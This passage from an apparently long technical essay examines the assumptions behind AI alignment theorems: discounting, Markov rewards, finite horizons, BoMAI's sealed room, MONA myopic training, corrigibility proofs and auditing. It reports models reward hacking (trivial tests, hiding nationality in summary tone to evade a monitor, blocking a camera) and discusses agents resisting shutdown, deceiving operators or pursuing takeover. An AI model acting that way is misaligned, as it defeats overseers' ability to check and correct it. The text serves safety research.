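which is the usual formula for a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

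The fifth axiom has less to do with impatience than the term "discount factor" suggests, since a perfectly patient person can satisfy it with γ(t) = 1. If γ(t) could be any number from 0 upwards, the axiom would require that adding the same first step to two histories never changes which one is better. The robot's owner violates this requirement by preferring a left turn at B after a left turn at A, but a right turn at B after a right turn at A. A positive γ(t) would give the same ranking at B after either turn, and γ(t) = 0 would make the owner indifferent to what happens at B.

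The axiom also allows the discount factor to vary from step to step, so the constant γ in most alignment proofs is a further assumption. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead derives a reward and a variable discount factor from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences held tomorrow. These premises determine the value of deterministic plans only, so valuing a policy that randomises, such as that of the soft-max human in the off-switch game, requires an additional axiom.

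### Averaging two discount factors

Even if each person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, the preferences of a group may not. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice discounts with γ = 0.9 and Bob with γ = 0.5, and the robot gives them equal weight.

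| Steps of delay | Alice | Bob | Average | Average as a share of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

With a constant discount factor, the last column would be constant. Here it rises towards 0.9, because Bob's reward has little weight at long delays. Suppose the robot can choose between a reward of 1 for both people immediately and a reward of 1.35 for both one step later. The later reward is worth 0.7 × 1.35 = 0.945, so the robot takes the immediate one. If we postpone both rewards by a step, the smaller is worth 0.7 and the larger 0.53 × 1.35 ≈ 0.716, so the robot plans to wait for the larger one. But once the smaller reward is available immediately, the robot takes it instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential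 Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites the general result that only discounting with a constant factor rules out such reversals.

Reversals can leave an agent much worse off. Pitis describes an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00, the least of these options.

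Pitis proves that a Markov reward with a single discount factor cannot, in general, express the combined preferences of several people. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and don't reverse over time. It also assumes that the combined preferences rank two options equally whenever everybody does, that everybody's preferences count, and that people may discount differently.

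If Alice finds two plans equally good and Bob doesn't, only Bob's preference affects the combined comparison, so postponing both plans by a step must shrink the combined preference by Bob's discount factor. If Bob is the indifferent one, it must shrink by Alice's. A single discount factor can meet both requirements only if Alice and Bob have the same one, in which case a weighted sum of their rewards represents their combined preferences. Equal discount factors are therefore a substantive assumption for the conclusion that one Markov reward can represent a group.

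Memory fixes this failure too. Pitis adds one number per person to the state that records how much the robot has discounted that person so far. When the discount factors are constant, as they are for Alice and Bob, the state needs only a clock. After one step, the robot gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob a weight of 0.5. A reward of 1 now is still worth 0.7 and a reward of 1.35 at the next step is still worth 0.716, so the robot waits as planned. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) also considers a single discount factor too restrictive, and develops a learning method for other kinds of discounting that keeps an agent's choices consistent over time.

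But the couple may not want consistency. After ten steps, Bob's weight is about 0.3% of Alice's. Bob still cares about the present as much as he did at the start, but the robot is following the plan that suited him then. Pitis objects that consistency lets preferences at the first moment determine everything that follows, and proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which current preferences gradually replace old ones.

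In a variant of the work example, the agent comes to prefer playing once every ten days. A fully consistent agent still plays once and then works forever. An agent that keeps 90% of its inherited weighting at each step plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the consistent agent's 3.20. Pitis also leaves open which discount factor the combined preference should have, calling this a normative question. An author who writes γ for a group of people without justifying it is assuming an answer to that question.

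### Goals that need more than memory

In their paper on the limitations of Markov rewards, Skalse and Abate find that these rewards can express hardly any of the tasks in three families. One family involves aversion to risk. Suppose we prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, the totals from one are a rescaled and shifted version of the totals from the other. Replacing the reward therefore cannot add the caution. The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, and Skalse and Abate don't know whether the result needs this.

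Here, remembering the reward collected so far is enough, because the agent can then work out how further reward would affect the goal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this method, called stock augmentation, which can also express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

Including more of the past in the state doesn't help with goals that violate independence. Suppose an owner wants a robot to do as much work as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1%. Plan X yields 10 units of work with a 2% chance of an accident, and plan Y yields 5 units with no risk, so the owner must choose Y. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the chosen plan or does nothing. Plan X then has a 1% chance of an accident and yields 5 units on average, against 2.5 for Y, so the owner prefers X. The coin toss reverses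 the preference, which can't happen when preferences follow expected utility. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

A collection of Markov rewards can express some goals that a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for every set of deterministic policies, there is a collection of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the robot at the junctions, two constraints are enough. It must turn left at least as often at A as at B, and at least as often at B as at A. The two consistent policies are the only deterministic ones that satisfy both.

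A designer might instead want safety to have absolute priority, with work only breaking ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences require an ordered pair of rewards like this. Such preferences violate continuity, because no amount of work can make up for even a small loss of safety. The paper also shows that optimal policies for ordered rewards, unlike those for limits on averages, keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards.

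In a finite MDP, a single reward can still select the same best policy as an absolute priority of safety over work, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Suppose that any two of these policies with different safety scores differ by at least 0.01, and that no two work scores differ by more than 100. Multiplying the safety scores by more than 10,000 before adding the work scores then gives the same best policy. But policies that randomise can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts, so the single reward will rank some slightly less safe policies above safer ones. Training that stops short of the optimum could end up with one of these less safe policies.

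Completeness is also a real restriction. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values we cannot compare or measure on a common scale. An owner who has no view on how to trade privacy against safety isn't indifferent between them, but a single reward can only represent the owner as indifferent or as preferring one.

Skalse and Abate's third family of tasks concerns what an agent *could* do. For example, an agent might be told to always keep a way back to where it started, whether or not it uses it. In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But the list changes with the environment, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The instruction "people must always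 be able to switch you off" has the same form. A Markov reward is therefore enough for a theorem about one fully known environment, but a claim that the same reward keeps an AI correctable wherever it operates would need further argument.

### Which alignment conclusions depend on the form

The original off-switch theorem doesn't depend on Markov rewards or discounting, because the game consists of one proposal and one answer. The theorem assumes only that the human can assign the action a value, U. The world-model theorem doesn't use rewards, and its goals depend on history.

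The power-seeking theorems concern the agent's own objective, so they can apply to a system built to maximise a Markov reward even if no Markov reward captures what its developers want. The limits on what Markov rewards can express matter more when a proof concludes that an AI does what people want because it maximises a Markov reward R. That conclusion requires R to express what people want, and for a group it may also require everyone to have the same discount factor.

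This problem most affects algorithms that learn rewards from people, because they usually assume a Markov reward when they interpret the data. Suppose an evaluator compares trajectories of the robot at the junctions and picks a consistent one over a mixed one 90% of the time. When the robot has turned left at A, these choices favour turning left at B, and when it has turned right at A, they favour turning right at B. If each comparison appears equally often, the two effects cancel out for an algorithm that assumes a Markov reward and the soft-max rule, as do the corresponding effects at A. The best fit then gives every turn at a junction the same reward, which implies that the evaluator doesn't care which way the robot turns, when in fact they have a strong preference. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) removes the assumption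 that people judge each step independently, and learns rewards that can depend on earlier steps.

A wrong assumption about discounting can be just as misleading when an algorithm infers what people want from what they do. In Skalse and Abate's paper on discounting, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor. Before buying the membership, they value the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they buy it. Afterwards, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home.

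An observer who assumes a constant discount factor can't explain this with the true rewards, because buying a membership and going home is worse than just going home. If going home is worth 0, the observer has to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships they never use. Skalse and Abate prove that when people don't discount by a constant factor, their behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the algorithm knows exactly how they discount. Most of their results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights sum to infinity over an endless future.

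## Finite horizons that make a safety guarantee possible

Skalse and Abate's limit on episode length is a mathematical convenience. In other results, the conclusion holds because the interaction ends. A standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0.

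Suppose both players know which round is the last. In that round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect. In the round before, they know they will both defect in the last one, so cooperating now can't earn them anything later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect in every round, however many there are.

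Now suppose the game never ends and the players discount by γ. Each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Against this strategy, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if γ is 0.5 or more. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14, and at γ = 0.5 both are 6. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change, so a high γ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

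If γ is instead the chance that the game continues after each round, players can still cooperate at γ = 0.5, when they expect only one more round. A last round that both players can foresee prevents cooperation however far away it is, even if the game has ten thousand rounds. Cooperation can survive a short planning window that moves forward with each round. Players who always count the present round and the next one compare 3 + 3 from cooperating with 5 + 1 from defecting, which is just enough to sustain cooperation. If they count only the present round, they compare 3 with 5, and cooperation breaks down.

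The players also have to reason backwards from the end and expect each other to do so. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game in 1950, had an economist and a mathematician play it 100 times, and the two often cooperated.

The breakdown of cooperation is bad for two people who would both gain by cooperating, but it is useful when firms are cooperating to fix prices. It is also useful when an AI's early actions would help its later self get a reward that its developers never meant to give. Developers can prevent this kind of cooperation by ending the AI's rewards at a known point, or by having the AI count only the reward from the present step.

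### Rewards that end when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent chooses actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

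The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first. By then the agent has received all the reward it was trying to maximise, so taking over the world would earn it no more, even if it knew exactly how. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, though the agent may still seek power over what is in the room, including the operator.

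The argument needs both the cut-off and the sealed room. If the door were open during the episode, the agent could use the outside world to raise its reward before the end. If rewards in later episodes counted, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise them. The argument is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand, and Cohen and colleagues set a time limit only so that an episode can't last forever. The argument's substantive assumption is that the agent's rewards stop before its influence on the outside world begins.

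A discount factor can't replace the cut-off. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step by honest work, but would earn 1 per step forever from a takeover that begins when the door opens after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward from the takeover is worth about 30 at the start, while honest work in the first 50 steps is worth about 20, so the agent would give up all of that work to bring about the takeover. With a cut-off at step 50, the takeover is worth nothing to it. A discount and a cut-off could lead to the same choice in the shutdown decision at the start, but here only the cut-off removes the motive for a takeover.

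The proof does not require two other common assumptions, Markov dynamics and full observability for the AI. The world may depend on its whole history, and the agent sees only what the operator types.

### What the agent has to believe

BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something false. The computer stores each reward in memory after the operator enters it. The agent could come to believe that its reward is the stored number rather than the number the operator entered. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one.

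Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks only the room during the episode, and updates the outside world afterwards, should need fewer cells than one that tracks both at once. If the second model needs ten more cells and β is 0.1, it starts with a ten-billionth of the first model's weight, other things being equal. Evidence that fits both models equally well doesn't change that ratio.

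They call a model *benign* if the rewards in it don't depend on what the agent's actions in that episode cause outside. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It requires three further premises:

- The true environment is among the models the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
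- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The agent might have to consider every computable world to satisfy the first premise, so nobody could run the algorithm. The second premise is a conjecture. Cohen and colleagues support it by reporting that successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, which is indirect evidence at best. The theorem also concerns the limit, so it doesn't give the number of episodes after which the agent is safe.

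Even with a benign model, the agent has a reason to deceive the operator, because a convincing answer earns the same reward whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. But a wrong answer may do harm once the operator acts on it, because the cut-off removes the agent's motive to cause particular effects outside the room but does not prevent its answers from having effects there.

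### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to agents that developers can train today. They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages each action according to the reward for that action and for everything that follows. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, counts only the present step:

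reward for this step + approval of this step.

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Their proof uses a causal diagram in which no path from the action to anything the agent is rewarded for now passes through later states or rewards.

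In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. For example, if thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total reward is 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. Ordinary training uses this total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 for writing the tests, so it gives the model no reason to favour either kind.

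After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on unseen tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. The correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality and matched their cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor, by describing English applicants more negatively than otherwise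 identical Welsh ones. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions. The monitor made little difference, since ordinary training still led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries in a run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

The last environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. The agent could instead block the camera with a box first, then push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to hacking in 0.0% and the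 intended behaviour in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues built these environments so that cheating would take several steps, and MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one. For example, a programmer model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. They also tried an environment close to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Over a long horizon, the agents could gain by taking turns to win at a very low price, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them this and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents tried various ways to coordinate, such as signalling their limits through their opening bids, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also what they did under MONA.

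### Approval that brings the future back

A one-step horizon isn't enough to prevent hacking if the approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The model in training still counted only one step, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality.

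Another of their theorems shows that if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, an agent that optimises one step at a time ends up with the best policy for the whole task. The theorem was meant as a favourable result about performance. But in the camera environment, the highest-reward policy blocks the camera, so approval calculated this way would teach a one-step agent to block it too. MONA's safety therefore depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval as well as on the short horizon.

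The horizon can be longer than one step. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, they could use longer horizons before hacking appeared. In these experiments the horizon had to be shorter than the hack, and one step is a cautious choice when nobody knows how long the hacks are. Longer windows also overlap, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma, so a reward beyond the agent's current window can influence its later actions, which affect the rewards inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of ordinary training.

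### Safety over a fixed number of rounds

The off-switch game lasted one round, so its horizon was already finite. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends its own one-round result to a game of T rounds. In each round, the agent's reward combines five terms, listed here from highest weight to lowest: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Any copies the agent makes must have the same values.

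With several rounds, the agent might accept a loss on one of the safety terms now to gain more later. The proof rules this out by requiring the loss from a violation now to exceed anything later rounds could add, which requires a small discount factor γ. The paper says suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 in the best case, but increasing one weight to widen its safety margin also increases the possible value of later rounds, which every margin has to exceed. Solving for all the margins together requires γ to be below 1/11. An agent with that discount factor behaves as if it expected a tenth of a further round, so the multi-round guarantee covers only agents that hardly look beyond the present round. The paper suggests limiting the size of rewards when γ is larger, but doesn't work out the margins this would give.

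If the agent has learned its values imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the paper bounds the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound is the size of these errors multiplied by a constant and by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

A violation in a late round lowers the agent's discounted value very little, so a small planning error allows a large chance of one. With γ = 0.09, the bound multiplies the error by about 12 for two rounds, 17,000 for five and 2.8 billion for ten. A small γ keeps the future from outweighing safety now, but it also weakens the protection in later rounds. The bound is zero for every finite T if there are no errors, but with any error it soon exceeds 1 as T grows and then guarantees nothing.

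The paper also models the gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. It bounds the chance that the meter almost reaches 1, assuming none of the violations above occurs. The bound is about 61% for one round, 95% for ten and 99.5% for a hundred.

### What an auditor can check

In the game, the builders choose the agent's values. An attacker could later overwrite them, and an auditor would then have to judge an unfamiliar agent. The same paper proves that no general method can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something forbidden. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it step by step and disables the off switch if the program finishes. A method that could always determine whether such an agent is safe could also determine whether any program eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

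The difficulty disappears if the auditor asks only about the first H steps, because the auditor can then run the agent for H steps and watch. If the agent makes random choices, the auditor can in principle try every combination, though 100 coin tosses have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. The paper therefore uses a random sample of runs, and adds noise to the results so that the auditor learns nothing about the AI's weights or its users' data. It concludes that an auditor can efficiently decide whether the agent is safe over a finite horizon.

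The proof defines an agent as safe if its chance of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, but it supports a weaker conclusion because its test passes any agent with an estimated violation rate below 1/4. An agent that disables its switch in 10% of runs would normally pass. The finite horizon makes it possible in principle to determine whether an agent is safe, but rare violations still take many runs to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a million runs, an auditor would need about three million runs, and no number of clean runs could show that the probability is zero.

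An agent could also behave well for H steps and disable its switch at the next one, so the certificate is useful only if somebody stops the agent at step H. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should assemble AIs from components already proved safe and build in a stop, so that every run ends after finitely many steps.

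### Assumptions that engineers have to make true

These horizons are design conditions, not claims that the world ends after H steps. Similarly, the safety calculation for a lift may assume that it carries at most eight people. An engineer justifies this assumption by installing a sensor that stops the lift when the load is too heavy, not by showing that larger groups are rare. Unlike a tractability assumption, which may be false without affecting the conclusion, a design condition usually does affect it. The fact that existing systems don't meet the condition is no objection, but we have to ask whether engineers can make it true and whether it will stay true while the system is in use.

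BoMAI's premises differ widely by this standard. Writing software that stops counting rewards when the operator presses the button is easy, but building a room that nothing can leave is much harder. Cohen and colleagues propose a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, which may not contain an agent that discovers a new one. The conjecture about memory is a claim about models of the world, so engineering cannot make it true, and researchers will have to find out whether it holds.

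Someone has to check that a proof's conditions stay true, and keeping a condition true can be harder than making it true at the start. In the camera environment, longer horizons tended to improve performance until hacking appeared, so a developer who sees only the measured reward has a reason to lengthen them. Overseers who approve actions without seeing the outcomes may later read about them and adjust their ratings, which reintroduces some of the excluded information. Attackers may remove a corrigible agent's values.

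### Long tasks and far-sighted agents

A short horizon may also make an agent less useful. BoMAI can't run an experiment outside the room and use the result in the same episode. It can learn from the result in a later episode, but it won't plan for that. MONA's overseer has to recognise good moves in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring and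 correcting bad behaviour was enough for those systems.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera environment with a learned model. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That rate may overstate the difficulty, because Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that seldom manages to do anything will also seldom hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Short horizons can also make it harder to check an AI's plans against its own knowledge, because an agent with only one-step goals need not contain a world model that people could extract.

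A more basic objection is that a short training horizon need not produce a short-sighted agent. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a network trained myopically might still learn to plan ahead, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an AI could pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. Their theorem about incentives describes what training reinforces, not what the trained network computes. BoMAI avoids this gap because it is defined to maximise reward within the episode, but nobody can run it.

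Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA can remove far-sighted behaviour that an agent already has. In the camera environment, they took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA until it pushed in a single box instead. This took about as many steps as training a new agent. The agent at first blocked the camera in every episode, so training had many chances to correct it. If an agent carried out a plan only after training, there would be no such behaviour for MONA to correct during training.

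## How authors and reviewers can test an assumption

Other people can check an author's claim that an assumption is "only technical". The table lists the tests, using A for the assumption, B for the theorem's other assumptions and C for the conclusion.

| Test | If it goes one way | If it goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Trace A through the proof | No step uses A, so the proof already works without it | Some step uses A, so this proof needs it, but C may not |
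| Delete A and try to derive C again | A new proof shows that C does not need A, given B | Finding no proof shows nothing yet |
| Negate A and look for a counterexample | A case where B holds and C fails shows that C needs A or something in its place | Finding no such case shows nothing, unless the search covered every case |
| Swap A for a rival that contradicts it | If C still follows, it does not need A, but it may need something that A and the rival share | If C fails under the rival, that is a counterexample |
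| Move a number in A to its limit | If C also holds at the limit, excluding the limit was a convenience | If C changes there, the exclusion matters |
| Weaken A in stages | If a weaker version is enough, the rest of A was a convenience | A counterexample shows that the version is too weak |
| Delete assumptions in groups | If C survives, it needs none of the group | If C fails, it needs at least one of them |

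### Writing out the theorem

Testing starts with writing out C in full, including words such as "some", "every" and "now". For instance, a proof that *some* best policy waits for the human does not show that the AI has a reason to prefer waiting.

The assumptions are harder to write out, because some of them aren't among the paper's numbered assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop anyone from pressing it. One of the theorem's six stated premises is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Under these premises, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad's main objection is that nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

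Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10, being off at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, staying on is worth about 9, so it blocks the button. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, staying on is worth about −40, so it prefers to be off. The theorem holds in both cases because it only links the agent's preferences to its actions. Using it to predict that capable agents will resist an urgent request requires a further, unstated assumption. Thorstad's reply also depends on an assumption, that the agent cares about the catastrophe.

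The assumptions also have to be compatible. For example, an agent cannot earn a reward of 1 at every step forever, without discounting, and have a finite total reward. A theorem that assumes all three applies to no agent, and any conclusion follows from its assumptions. One concrete example that meets all the assumptions rules out such a contradiction. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, warn of a milder problem in software verification, where engineers constrain a model's environment so tightly that the verified program would not work in the real one.

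### Unused hypotheses in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The lines below state that in the off-switch game, acting at once is never worth more than waiting for a perfectly rational human.

```lean
theorem act_le_wait (U γ : ℝ) (hγ : γ < 1) : U ≤ max U 0 :=
  le_max_left U 0
```

The brackets contain the objects and hypotheses, and the claim comes after them. The second line is the proof, which cites a standard fact from Lean's library. The proof doesn't use the hypothesis `hγ`, that the discount factor is below 1, so Lean prints the warning "unused variable `hγ`". The author can delete the hypothesis and the proof will still pass.

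The next version assumes instead that the action is not harmful.

```lean
theorem act_le_wait' (U : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ U) : U ≤ max U 0 :=
  le_of_eq (max_eq_left h).symm
```

Lean prints no warning here, because the proof uses the hypothesis `h` to show that max(U, 0) equals U. But the earlier proof established the same claim without `h`. The hypothesis would be necessary if the claim were that max(U, 0) equals U, since for U = −1 the maximum is 0.

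A linter, a program that prints such warnings, can miss even an unused hypothesis. Gouëzel (2025), in *unused argument linter*, reports a case from a review of a contribution to Lean's library. The proof clearly did not use a hypothesis about the size of a set J, but the linter gave no warning because an automated step had touched the hypothesis. Rewriting that step did not help at first, because the new version replaced J with the empty set everywhere, including in the unused hypothesis. Another rewrite triggered the warning. Lean's documentation also describes a linter for certain hypotheses that a proof may use but could replace with classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

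### Deletion and counterexamples

A more reliable test is to delete the hypothesis and run the checker again. In *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*, Avigad, Commelin and colleagues (2024) do this with a fact from linear algebra. If a linear map multiplies two nonzero vectors x and y by different numbers, then ax + by is zero only when a and b are both zero. Their proof assumed that the numbers form a field, where division by anything except zero is possible. Since the proof never divides, they tried a ring, where division may be impossible.

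Lean rejected a step that changed the order of two factors. It accepted the original proof, unchanged, after two assumptions were added: that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and that a nonzero number times a nonzero vector is never zero.

Lean's error message showed only that this proof depends on the order of multiplication not mattering. A counterexample, which is not in the article, shows that the result does too. The quaternions are a number system with units i, j and k, in which ij = k but ji = −k. The map that multiplies every quaternion by i on the right sends 1 to i, which is i times 1, and j to −k, which is −i times j. It therefore multiplies 1 and j by different numbers, but j·1 + (−1)·j = 0. All the other assumptions hold for the quaternions, so the result must fail because the order of multiplication matters.

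*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes AI agents that check a paper together with its authors and report a result as wrong only if they find a counterexample within the paper's setting. In one case, the authors studied the effect of a treatment on people hit by an extreme, unobserved shock. They assumed that, among people with the same observed traits, those who received the treatment and those who didn't would respond to it in the same way. But their proof also required this to hold among people hit by the same shock.

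In the agents' counterexample, the outcome for treated people grows with the shock. The outcome that untreated people would have had under treatment is largest when the shock is smallest. Across all shocks, the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes under treatment, so the stated assumption holds. But in an extreme shock, the treatment would do almost nothing for the untreated half, so the true effect is 3/4, while the paper's formula gives 3/2.

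The authors accepted a repair that kept the formula and added four conditions that the proof uses. The counterexample shows that the original assumptions were not enough, but not that the theorem needs all four new conditions. If the only counterexamples are cases readers would exclude anyway, such as a quantity with zero variance, the agents just add a side condition.

### Rivals and limits

A good rival assumption is false in a different way from the original. The soft-max human in the off-switch game errs mainly when little is at stake, so a useful rival would be a human who errs when the stakes are high. In the hotel example, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, and booking at once yields 10. If the human errs 20% of the time regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth 12.8, so the AI waits.

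Suppose instead that the human is always right when the booking would gain or lose less than 30, and otherwise tosses a coin. This human also errs 20% of the time overall, but waiting is worth only 9.5, so the AI books without asking. The pattern of errors is therefore substantive for the claim that a human who is right 80% of the time is reliable enough.

A limit test takes a number in the assumption to its extreme. In the shutdown problem, an agent complies if the penalty for resisting exceeds γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Some finite penalty deters the agent for every γ below 1, but none does at γ = 1, so the claim that a large enough penalty exists depends on excluding γ = 1. The claim that the agent resists when the penalty is 5 is true for every γ above 5/6, including 1, so excluding γ = 1 is only a convenience for that claim.

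A result can also jump when the horizon goes from finite to infinite. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, rational players can cooperate in an endless game but not in a game of known length, however long, so the endless game is a poor approximation to a very long one.

Authors often avoid stating a limit by writing "for γ sufficiently close to 1", and a reviewer should ask whether one value of γ works for every case. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that starts with any reward function that makes shutdown optimal. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown stops being optimal once γ is above some threshold, which may depend on the reward function. If there are finitely many reward functions, the highest of their thresholds works for all of them. If there are infinitely many, the thresholds may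 come arbitrarily close to 1, and no single γ below 1 is high enough for all of them. So assuming finitely many reward functions may be substantive for a claim about all of them at once, even though it looks like a convenience.

### Removing assumptions together

Testing assumptions one at a time can give a false result. Suppose an author assumes both a discount factor of 0.9 and a known end nine steps away, and proves that a large enough finite penalty will make the agent accept shutdown. The table shows how large the penalty must be.

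| | Nine steps left | No end |
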